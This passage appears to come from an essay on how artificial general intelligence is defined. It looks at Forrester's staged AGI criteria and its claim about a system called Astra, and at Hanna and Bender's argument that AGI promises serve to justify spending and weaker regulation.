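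A precise definition can still be a poor one. A company could earn $100 billion from a program that only placed advertisements. Forrester had published its criteria in August 2025, well before Astra, and announced that Astra met them as a "barely competent" AGI. IEEE Spectrum's *Will we know artificial general intelligence when we see it?* recommends that the term usually come with "an asterisk, and a benchmark". Forrester supplied something like both, but its first stage requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is nearly what most people mean by narrow AI.

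Hanna and Bender also make a political argument, that promises of AGI help to justify huge spending on data centres and limits on regulation, and draw attention away from problems that governments could address now. A precise definition would only make it easier to check whether AGI had been delivered. It wouldn't answer this argument, which doesn't depend on the term being vague.
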